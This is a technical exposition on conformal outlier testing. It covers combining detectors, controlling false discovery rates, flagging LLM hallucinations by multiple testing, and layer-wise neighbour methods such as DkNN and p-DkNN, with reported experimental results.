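Even with one detector and one input, a split conformal test limits the share of genuine inputs it flags to ε only on average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, the test flags every input that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. If the calibration set happens to contain few strange inputs, that score is too low, and the test flags more than 5% of genuine inputs for as long as the user keeps the set.

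*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* starts from a result by Vovk. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 99 and ε = 0.05, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of users have a false-alarm rate above 5%, and 2.5% have one above 10%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is only 0.7 points, and 90% of users have a rate below 5.9%.

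Calibration-conditional p-values guard against an unlucky calibration set. The user picks a small probability δ, such as 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every ε at once.

To construct them, one converts the scores of genuine inputs to a uniform scale, on which the n sorted calibration scores behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. One then chooses limits b₁ to bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i, and replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. This argument requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones.

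With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, one version of the method raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A cruder method that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the lowest one to about 0.04. The difference matters most when testing many inputs, because only very low p-values then count as evidence.

### Several detectors on one input

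Suppose three detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the user rejects an input if any of them does. Like using the smallest of three p-values, this raises the overall false-alarm rate to 14.3% if the detectors are independent, and to 15% if their false alarms never coincide. Requiring all three to reject always keeps the rate at or below 5%, but an outlier that only one detector can recognise will pass.

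The program in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) suggests changes that would turn an unfavourable decision about a person, such as a refused loan, into a favourable one. It discards a suggestion if any of three detectors flags the resulting profile as too unusual. On real profiles from census data, the detectors individually flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so together they must have flagged between 7.1% and 17.9%. Ali notes that calibrating each detector at 5% does not guarantee a 5% limit for the three together.

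On a set of credit data, the strict filter reduced the share of people who received a suggestion from 92% to 32%. On the census data, a detector that the search had not used flagged 16% of suggestions made without the filter and 7% of those made with it. However, among people who received a suggestion both with and without the filter, the flagged share fell by only three percentage points.

Adding up the detectors' scores can hide an outlier. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with two independent scores that have a standard normal distribution for genuine inputs. If an outlier raises the mean of one score by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the distribution of their sum doesn't change, so a test of the sum at ε = 0.05 catches only 5% of these outliers. A test that rejects when the smaller p-value is at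 most 0.025, or when both are at most 0.05, catches 85%. The sum does better when both scores rise, catching 41% of outliers if both means go up by 1, compared with 32% for the p-value test.

Magesh and colleagues use a version of Hommel's rule. They sort the K p-values and flag the input if, for any j, the jth smallest is at most

ε · j / (K · c · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The factor c, which is slightly above 1 or as high as 2, allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate for that set is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, no matter how the detectors depend on each other. With 11 detectors, ε = 0.1 and c = 2, a single detector can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is 0.0015 or less. A smaller c makes the test more powerful but requires more calibration data.

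They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 photographs with 5,000 calibration images. For a network called DenseNet, they combined nine scores. Four were Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far a layer's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the features' normal spread. Four were Gram scores, which measure how far the correlations among a layer's features fall outside the range seen in training. The ninth was the free energy. The table shows the percentage of outliers caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The vote flags an image if at least half of the nine scores exceed their thresholds.

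| Outliers | Mahalanobis, one layer | Gram, summed over layers | Energy | Vote | Sorted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 97.2 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 84.1 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 83.8 | 97.8 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 83.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 81.7 | 96.3 |

Energy was the best single score for three of the four kinds of outlier and by far the worst for the fourth, house numbers. The combination did well on all four. The vote did poorly, probably because many outliers get unusual scores from only a few of the detectors.

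Part of the gain came from using more layers. Combining only the four Mahalanobis distances caught 95.2% of the ImageNet outliers, compared with 82.8% for one layer. But adding detectors can lower the detection rate, because each one makes the thresholds stricter for the others. Without the Gram scores, the combination caught 98.1% of those outliers, slightly more than with all nine scores.

If the detectors are independent for genuine inputs, Fisher's method avoids most of this loss. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues applied it to generative models in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022). These models learn the distribution of unlabelled images and give each new image a likelihood. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs usually gave house numbers *higher* likelihoods than photographs, so a low likelihood was a poor sign of an outlier. The probability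 that a random house number got a lower likelihood than a random photograph, a measure called AUROC, was only 0.06 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Bergamin and colleagues therefore combined two other tests. The typicality test measures how far an image's log-likelihood is above or below the average. The score test measures how much training on the image would change the model's parameters.

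Their example with normally distributed data shows why both tests are useful. A genuine point consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, whose squares sum to about 1,000, give or take 45. A point with 1,000 zeros has the highest density, yet no genuine point looks like it. The typicality test detects this point easily, but the score test misses it because the score statistic is 0, the least suspicious value possible. The score test can detect two points whose numbers are all positive but otherwise normal. The typicality test misses them because each has an ordinary sum of squares. The score test adds the two points together, then sums the squares, which gives about 3,270, compared with about 2,000 for two genuine points.

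On real images, the benefit of combining the tests depended on the model. Bergamin and colleagues trained five models on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as outliers. For one model, the AUROC was 0.83 for typicality, 0.88 for the score test and 0.94 for both combined. For another, typicality was no better than guessing, at 0.48, and combining it with the score test lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86. The combination beat both tests for three of the five models, and also for three of five with photographs and house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the similar CIFAR-100 as outliers, every method had an AUROC below 0.6.

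Fisher's method was justified here because the two tests were nearly independent. Bergamin and colleagues checked this for one of the clothing models by confirming that the combined values of genuine images followed the distribution expected under independence. Several distances computed from neighbouring layers of one network would probably fail that check.

### Doubtful answers from language models

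Language models sometimes give confident but false answers, known as hallucinations. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses the same rule of sorted p-values to flag questions likely to produce them. The null hypothesis is that the model can answer the question reliably, and the calibration set consists of questions it does answer reliably.

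For each question, they draw 20 answers from the model and compute four scores of how much the answers vary:

- Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.
- Alpha semantic entropy does the same with a different method of grouping.
- The spectral score treats similarity as a matter of degree and is computed from a graph that links similar answers.
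- Lexical similarity compares the wording of the answers.

A question counts as reliably answered if at least 18 of the 20 answers share enough wording with a reference answer. Li and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and questions about a given text (CoQA), using 1,000 calibration questions. The table shows the percentage of unreliably answered questions detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

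| Questions and model | Worst single score | Best single score | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 40.0 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 54.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 84.8 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
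| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 45.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 |

Combining the scores mainly protects against choosing a bad one. The best single score changed from case to case, but the combination was never more than 4.5 points behind it. Lexical similarity was the best score twice on CoQA and the worst every time on TriviaQA, so a user who relied on it could have done very badly. The spectral score and alpha semantic entropy, however, each caught an average of 75.4% of unreliable questions over the eight cases, nearly as many as the combination's 76.1%.

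The guarantee on false alarms does not cover these figures, because Li and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment to reach a false-alarm rate of 10%. They acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee. With four scores, ε = 0.1 and c = 2, the formula of Magesh and colleagues gives a confidence of only about two in three for 1,000 questions, but over 99% for 3,000. Li and colleagues tried 3,000 by mixing the two sets of questions. This usually raised the share caught, but lowered it from 81.7% to 78.1% for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. Mixing also undermines exchangeability if all the new questions come from one of the two sets.

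All four scores measure inconsistency, so if a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, the scores are low and the answer passes. The labels can also be wrong, since a correct answer in unexpected words can count as a hallucination.

### One detector on many inputs

As with the loaded coins, most alarms can be false when outliers are rare, even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 1,000 inputs include ten outliers and a test at ε = 0.05 catches eight of them, about 86% of its alarms are false. If a person has to investigate every alarm, the user may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms.

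The standard method is the 1995 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The user chooses a target rate q and sorts the m p-values from low to high. The procedure finds the largest rank j at which the p-value is at most qj/m, and flags the inputs with the j lowest p-values. The example below has ten inputs and q = 0.1, and the three p-values not shown are 0.55, 0.74 and 0.92.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
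|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.380 |
| Limit (0.1 × rank/10) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the procedure flags the first five inputs, including the fourth, although its p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the two inputs with p-values of at most 0.01. The limits make sense because, if all ten inputs were genuine, about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of them would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and 0.5 false alarms among five alarms is 10%.

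The original proof assumed independent p-values, but p-values computed from the same calibration set are correlated. If the set happens to contain few strange inputs, the p-values of all new inputs are too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the correlation between two genuine inputs' p-values is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs this is only about 0.001, but the effect accumulates over a large batch. When a batch of genuine inputs is three times as large as the calibration set, Fisher's method at ε = 0.05 wrongly finds outliers in it about 20% of the time.

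The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not have this problem. The paper proves that the p-values are positively dependent in a strong sense, meaning roughly that a higher p-value for one genuine input never makes high p-values for the others less likely. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure still works under this kind of dependence. The false discovery rate is therefore at most q times the share of genuine inputs in the batch, if the genuine inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. Magesh and colleagues point out that the proof does not apply when several detectors test one input, because their p-values depend on each other through that input. Their rule therefore needs the extra factor 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

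If many inputs are outliers, the procedure is stricter than necessary, and a correction by John Storey partly corrects this. It estimates the share of genuine inputs from the number of high p-values, since outliers rarely have them. In the example, three of the ten p-values are above 0.5. Storey's formula adds one to this count and divides by five, the number expected if all ten inputs were genuine, which gives an estimated share of 0.8. Running the procedure at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 raises the sixth limit to 0.075, so it also flags the sixth input. The paper proves that this correction also keeps the false discovery rate below q for conformal p-values.

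A single outlier is hard to detect in a large batch. With 1,000 inputs and q = 0.1, the limit for the lowest p-value is 0.0001, and reaching it requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With only 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least ten inputs have that p-value or, for some k above 10, at least k inputs have p-values of 0.0001k or less.

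### Guarantees for the batch at hand

The false discovery rate is an average over calibration sets as well as batches, so a user with an unlucky calibration set can see a higher rate for as long as they use it. The calibration-conditional p-values described above correct for this. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* compared them with ordinary p-values on batches in which 10% of the inputs were outliers, with q = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and Storey's correction. The detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The middle column shows the false discovery rate that nine users in ten stayed below.

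| Data | False discovery rate, ordinary → adjusted | Outliers caught, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensors | 22.8% → 19.8% | 98.1% → 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% → 20.2% | 67.9% → 61.1% |
| Network intrusions | 23.0% → 16.8% | 75.4% → 68.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% → 17.3% | 41.7% → 9.6% |
| Mammograms | 28.6% → 17.0% | 17.6% → 5.9% |

Ordinary p-values kept the average rate close to 20% or below in all five cases. The adjustment removed few detections where the detector separated outliers clearly, but it removed most of them on digits and mammograms. In those cases the loss seems large for the extra assurance, and a larger calibration set would be a better remedy where one is available.

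Even if the rate is right for a user's calibration set, the actual share of false alarms in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if the user tries q = 0.05, finds too few outliers and switches to 0.1. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms. With probability 1 − δ, the bound holds at all thresholds at once, so the user can choose a threshold after seeing the results.

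The joint distribution of genuine inputs' p-values depends only on the number of calibration inputs and the number of new ones, so Song and colleagues can simulate it with random numbers, whatever the data and the detector. From many simulations, they derive an upper limit on how many genuine inputs have a p-value below each threshold. If the limit is 12 for a threshold of 0.05 and the test flags 40 inputs below that threshold, at most 12 of these 40 alarms, or 30%, are false.

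A simple argument can tighten the bound. If at most three of the 20 lowest p-values belong to genuine inputs, then at most eight of the 25 lowest do, because the five extra p-values add at most five genuine inputs. Song and colleagues also use the number of high p-values to put an upper limit on the number of genuine inputs in the batch. In their experiments, the bounds were considerably tighter than earlier ones, especially at low thresholds, which matter most for finding outliers.

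### Using location, time and source

Outliers often occur together. For example, attacks on a computer network may cluster in certain hours, so a moderately strange connection deserves more suspicion during those hours. But giving some inputs more weight than others breaks the symmetry that conformal p-values rely on.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) pairs each new input with a known genuine one, called its mirror. The method divides both p-values in a pair by the same weight, which is higher where outliers seem common. If the new input is genuine, it is as likely as its mirror to have the lower weighted p-value. The method flags a new input when its value is lower than its mirror's and below a threshold, so the number of mirrors that meet the equivalent conditions estimates the number of false alarms. If 40 new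 inputs and three mirrors meet them, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%.

The weights can be learned from the new inputs, provided that swapping an input with its mirror would not change the weights. Sun and colleagues use the same principle to choose among several detectors, and they prove that the false discovery rate stays below the target. The method needs a mirror for every new input, in addition to the calibration set. At a target of 10%, it also flags nothing unless at least ten new inputs win, because the estimate always counts one extra false alarm.

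Sometimes the user has to judge a whole data source. A hospital that wants to buy X-ray images from other hospitals may accept a few unsuitable images but not many. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that at most a chosen share of a source's data are outliers. If the hospital tolerates 20% outliers, about 80 or more of 100 sample images from an acceptable source should be genuine, and about half of those (40 or more) should have p-values above 0.5. If only 20 of the 100 images have p-values that high, the source probably contains too many outliers.

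Vejling and colleagues turn this count into a valid p-value for each source and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across sources. This limits the expected share of acceptable sources among those the hospital excludes, but not the number of contaminated sources that remain. If the sample is small, most of the contaminated sources may remain.

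## Checking support in the layers of a neural network

A neural network can supply several detectors, because each layer turns an input into a different list of numbers. In an image classifier, early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to larger patterns. An image of a 4 should resemble other 4s at most layers, but an image of the letter K may resemble 4s at one layer and 7s at another. To use this difference, Magesh and colleagues combined distances from four layers in one test.

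In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced an earlier method, DkNN, which finds the training images most similar to the new one at each layer and checks whether their labels agree. They reason that if a network mistakes a 4 for a 9, some layer must have moved the image from near the 4s to near the 9s, so the labels of its neighbours should change from one layer to the next.

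### How DkNN works

DkNN leaves the trained network unchanged and processes a new image in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the most similar outputs and note their labels.
3. For each proposed label, count the neighbours that have a different label, and add up the counts over all layers. This sum is the nonconformity score.
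4. Rank the score among those of the calibration images, computed with their true labels, to get a p-value.

The predicted label, credibility and confidence follow from the p-values as usual. DkNN measures the similarity of two lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them. Some layers output tens of thousands of numbers per image, so DkNN uses a fast search that finds approximate nearest neighbours.

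Suppose a digit classifier has three layers and k = 5. Each image then has 15 neighbours, and scores range from 0 to 15.

| Image | Neighbours at layer 1 | At layer 2 | At layer 3 | Score as 4 | Score as 7 | Score as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 4, 4, 4, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Letter K | 4, 4, 7, 9, 9 | 4, 7, 7, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

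Suppose the 19 calibration scores are eight 0s, four 1s, three 2s, two 3s, a 5 and a 6. The clear 4 scores 3 for its correct label, and four calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is (1 + 4)/20 = 0.25 for that label. It is 0.05 for the others. The K gets 0.05 for every label, so a test at ε = 0.05 rejects it. At the last layer alone, the K looks much like a 4, since four of its five neighbours are 4s, but the test rejects it because of the disagreement at the earlier layers.

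DkNN pools the layers' counts before it calibrates, so the usual guarantee holds even if the layers depend on each other, provided the calibration images are used in neither the training nor the neighbour search. Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves out the 1 that counts the new image, so the K's p-values would be 0 instead of 0.05. With the 750 calibration images they used for digits, this omission changes a p-value by at most 1/751.

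### Credibility compared with softmax

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The networks were small even for 2018, with a few convolutional layers followed by one or more other layers. They searched over settings and chose k = 75, with 750 calibration images for the two digit tasks and 850 for the traffic signs. DkNN classified about as well as the networks, with an accuracy of 99.1% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers and 93.6% on traffic signs, compared with the networks' 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4%.

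They then showed the networks unfamiliar images and compared the average credibility with the average top softmax value.

| Network trained on | Images shown | Softmax | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters A to J in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
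| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

DkNN credibility and softmax confidence are on different scales, so the gap between these averages doesn't show that DkNN is much better. A credibility of 6% is informative only when compared with the credibility of genuine digits. Lehmann and Ebner (2022) measured both in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*. A network trained on ordinary digits had an average DkNN credibility of 0.80 on digits and 0.08 on Japanese characters. A network trained on house numbers averaged 0.50 on house numbers and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and one trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.53 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.22 on house numbers.

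The average of 0.80 for digits is well above the average of about 0.5 that a good classifier normally has, probably because of ties. If all the neighbours of an image agree, its score is 0 and its p-value is 1, and this happens often with easy digits. If roughly three in four digits tied for the lowest score, the average would be 0.80.

A test with a smaller gap between its average scores can still separate two groups better. Dziedzic and colleagues repeated the comparison on digits and letters with the same network design. DkNN credibility averaged 0.66 on digits and 0.06 on letters, while softmax averaged 0.99 and 0.94. The softmax average for letters was far higher than the 0.33 found in 2018. Yet when they set both thresholds to accept 95.6% of genuine digits, DkNN accepted 23.5% of the letters and softmax 20.0%. Softmax values for genuine digits were so close to 1 that the threshold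 could be set at 0.974, which rejected most letters.

Papernot and McDaniel also judged credibility by how closely it matched the share of correct predictions. This criterion suits a probability but not a p-value, because even a perfect classifier would give some correct predictions a credibility of 0.1 or less.

The neighbours themselves can help explain why a network gave an answer. An image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer were basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, the answer changed to "racket" and the neighbours to tennis players on grass, so the ball had probably contributed to the first answer. They also looked for test images of digits and house numbers for which DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than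 the recorded one. Several of the recorded labels were wrong or doubtful.

### Why label counts miss distance

DkNN uses only the labels of an input's k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. For example, the five nearest neighbours of the imaginary flower with a 20 cm sepal are all *versicolor*, so its score for that label is 0 and its credibility is 1, although no known flower is nearly as large.

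The same thing happened in the test by Dziedzic and colleagues with three clusters of points in a plane. DkNN accepted all of the new points placed ten standard deviations beyond one cluster, and 99.9% of a group midway between the clusters. The midway points were about equally far from all three clusters, but the network's layers had probably pushed most of them towards one cluster, as a classifier is trained to do, so their neighbours agreed.

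### How p-DkNN uses distances

Dziedzic and colleagues designed *p-DkNN* to fix this. It compares distances instead of counting labels, and abstains unless the evidence favours a class. It takes its neighbours from a held-out validation set, because a network may treat its training images differently from new ones.

At each layer, the program finds the k validation images nearest to the input image and groups their distances by class. It then applies an analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several groups have the same mean. If the result is significant, the program runs a t-test on every pair of classes, which compares the difference between two means with the variation within the groups. A low p-value for classes 4 and 9 means that the neighbours labelled 4 are closer to the input image than those labelled 9 by more than chance would explain. If the analysis of variance is not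 significant, the program uses its p-value for every pair of classes at that layer.

The many tests could produce false positives, so the program next adjusts all their p-values to control the false discovery rate. Then it merges the adjusted p-values by doubling their average, a rule that allows for any dependence between the layers. It merges first over layers and then over rival classes. Suppose the adjusted p-values for 4 against 9 are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010 at three layers. Their average is 0.005, which doubles to 0.010. If the merged p-value for 4 against 7 is 0.020, the average over the two rivals is 0.015, which doubles to a final p-value of 0.030 for "4".

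If the lowest final p-value is below the chosen level, the program gives an answer. It picks the label by effect size, which can separate the labels when several p-values are significant. The effect size is the difference between the mean distances divided by their standard deviation, averaged over layers and rival labels.

Another check rejects distant inputs. The program computes the convex hull of the validation images for the predicted class, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and rejects any image further from the hull than a preset limit. In the plane, this check was responsible for every rejection in the distant group, because those points were much closer to one cluster than to the others.

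### Mixed results on real images

On photographs and scans, Dziedzic and colleagues compared *p-DkNN* with DkNN and a plain softmax threshold. They set each method to accept about the same share of genuine images, which was 96% for digits, 91% for pictures of clothing, and 89% to 90% for house numbers and traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted.

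| Network trained on | Images shown | Softmax | DkNN | *p-DkNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 20.0 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Digits | Clothing | 6.8 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| Clothing | Letters | 77.4 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| Clothing | Digits | 74.8 | 44.1 | 16.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.1 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| House numbers | Traffic signs | 54.5 | 33.0 | 36.2 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
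| Traffic signs | House numbers | 21.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |

Softmax was best in three rows, DkNN in two and *p-DkNN* in three. The two neighbour methods helped most where softmax did badly, and *p-DkNN* was never the worst of the three. But *p-DkNN* still accepted between 16% and 41% of images that showed none of the classes the network was trained on.

The experiment behind this table used a reduced version of the method, which took its neighbours from the training set and left out the analysis of variance, the correction for multiple testing, the effect sizes and the convex hull. Because this version lacked the check that produced the perfect score on the distant cluster, that score is weak evidence of how the method performs in this table.

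On traffic signs, DkNN rejected images with a credibility below 0.04, so it should have rejected at most about 4% of genuine signs, but it rejected 10%. Chance variation in a calibration set of about 850 images is far too small to explain the difference, so the calibration signs were probably not exchangeable with the test signs.

### Images altered to mislead the network

The same groups measured how their methods respond to images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. On digits altered by one method, the network classified 0.7% correctly and DkNN 94.4%. On images altered by a second method, DkNN classified only 16.8% of digits and 13.6% of traffic signs correctly. Papernot and McDaniel stress that most of the remaining errors had low credibility, so a user could have rejected them.

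Lehmann and Ebner found the same pattern with four kinds of alteration. Average credibility was 0.07 to 0.14 on altered digits and 0.80 on ordinary ones. The gap was narrower for house numbers, where altered images averaged 0.22 to 0.31 and ordinary ones 0.50.

In one of the attacks that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, *p-DkNN* still accepted most altered images: 51.8% of digits, 57.5% of clothing, 82.6% of traffic signs and 92.9% of house numbers. It accepted altered house numbers slightly more often than genuine ones. DkNN accepted 64.6% to 94.6% of altered images and softmax accepted nearly all, so both neighbour methods improved on softmax, but only slightly for house numbers and traffic signs.

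When Papernot and McDaniel attacked DkNN itself, they changed its answer for 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They argue that many of the images that fooled it had become ambiguous to people too, or showed the wrong digit. This is a fair point about those images, but it would not much reassure someone who relies on the system to read house numbers. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst (2019) add that they don't claim the underlying network is robust, since DkNN leaves it unchanged.

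### Do the p-values in *p-DkNN* mean what they should?

There is a good case that DkNN's p-values are more proper than those of *p-DkNN*, although Dziedzic and colleagues named *p-DkNN* for what they call its proper p-values. DkNN's are ordinary conformal p-values, except that they leave out the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator, and they are valid if the images are exchangeable. The t-tests in *p-DkNN* need assumptions that nearest neighbours violate.

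A t-test assumes that the measurements in each group are a random sample, but the k nearest distances are the smallest in the whole validation set, so they all lie below the same cut-off. Suppose 90 of the 100 nearest images are 4s and ten are 9s, with each class spread evenly around the new image. Within the cut-off, the distances to the 4s and the 9s then have the same distribution, so a t-test finds no difference. The 90 to 10 majority, which DkNN would use, does not affect the means.

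If all 100 neighbours are 4s, there are no 9s to compare them with. The program then has to assign a p-value of 0 or 1 by convention, so it doesn't actually test the clearest cases. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried leaving out the absent classes. The program then rejected only 0.4% of digits, but also only 44% of letters.

The distances aren't independent either, because they are all measured from the same new image and its neighbours often resemble each other. A t-test still counts each neighbour as separate evidence. If the mean distances to two classes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the p-value is about 0.31 with 50 neighbours per class and below one in a million with 5,000. Storing more images could therefore make almost any input look decisively closer to one class without adding information about that input.

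A low doubled average shows only that at least one of the averaged hypotheses is false. For the label "4", this means that the image is closer to the 4s than to at least one rival class, but a user would want it to be closer to the 4s than to every rival class. With 43 traffic signs, an image could be exactly tied between two signs and clearly closer to them than to the other 41. The tie has a p-value of 0.5 at each layer, and doubling the average across layers gives 1. Averaging this 1 with 41 values near 0 and doubling again gives 2/42 = 0.048, which is low enough for an answer at the 5% level.

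Dziedzic and colleagues gave the layers unequal weights and tuned the threshold for each data set instead of relying on the nominal level, because the strict version described earlier rejected too many genuine digits. For digits, the last layer had 94% of the weight and the threshold was 0.0019. For house numbers, the figures were 81% and 0.15. They note that they multiplied the p-values by the weights and then took an ordinary average, which departs from Vovk and Wang's rule. With four layers, the result is a quarter of the valid one.

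After all this tuning, the final number is better understood as a score than as a p-value. This need not be a problem, because ranking it among the scores of fresh calibration images would give a valid conformal p-value. The weights are harder to reconcile with the idea behind the method. The test gives 94% of the weight to the last layer of the digit network, which contains the raw scores for the ten labels, so it hardly checks the other layers.

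### Comparing neighbours with the usual pattern

DkNN treats every neighbour with a different label as evidence against the prediction. At an early layer, however, even an ordinary image of a 4 may have many neighbours with other labels. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the labels of an image's neighbours with the mix that is normal for its predicted class at that layer.

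Their score for one layer is the sum of kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (k·πᵢ)) over the classes, where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is the usual share of that class. Suppose k = 20 and images classified as 4 usually have 80% 4s, 15% 9s and 5% 7s among their neighbours. An image with sixteen 4s, three 9s and one 7 matches these shares exactly and scores 0. One with ten 4s, four 9s and six 7s scores 7.2, mostly because of the 7s. An image with twenty 4s scores 4.5 because complete agreement is also unusual at this layer, whereas DkNN would give that image the best possible score.

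The program turns each layer's score into a p-value by ranking it among genuine images with the same predicted class. It can also do this for pairs of layers, to catch unusual combinations. It then merges the p-values by Fisher's method or the harmonic mean. Fisher's method assumes that the layers are independent, which they are not, but the program sets its final threshold from the merged values of genuine images. This works like the recalibration of combined p-values, but because the same images also supplied the usual shares, the false-alarm rate is only approximately right. A variant skips the merging, treats the scores of all layers as one point, and measures how isolated that point is among the points for genuine images.

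Raghuram and colleagues add a second comparison for altered images. If someone has altered a 4 so that the network reads it as a 9, the image should look unusual among images read as 9s and fairly normal among genuine 4s. The score is high when both are true.

Raghuram and colleagues tested the method on letters shown to a digit classifier, and on house numbers and CIFAR-100 objects shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected more of the unfamiliar images than DkNN in every case. A detector based on Mahalanobis distances did better still, but it had the advantage of training on outliers. They used half of the outlier classes to train it and the other half for testing. A user who has no idea what the unsupported inputs will look like can't train such a detector.

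Their method still depends on labels and ignores how far away the neighbours are. In the test with clusters in a plane, it accepted 97.5% of the distant points and 87.1% of those midway. Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score of 2018, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, accepted 4.0% of the distant points and 0.5% of those midway. On real images, however, Dziedzic and colleagues found that the Trust Score did worse than both *p-DkNN* and the method of Raghuram and colleagues. Those two did about equally well on digits, and the method of Raghuram and colleagues was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10.

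### Using one layer instead of all

Searching for neighbours at every layer is slow. In the experiments of Lehmann and Ebner, DkNN took 304 seconds to process 9,250 digits. They cut this to 24 seconds by clustering the training images beforehand, so that the program only has to find a new image's cluster at each layer. An image gets a credibility of 0 if no single class appears in its clusters at every layer. Otherwise, its credibility is a weighted average over layers of how often calibration images of the class fall into the same clusters. This average lacks the guarantee of a conformal p-value because it is not a rank. It also depends on a threshold for how rare a class must be in a cluster to be ignored. On CIFAR-10, average credibility was 0.84 for familiar images and 0.57 for unfamiliar ones with one threshold, and 0.35 and 0.15 with another.

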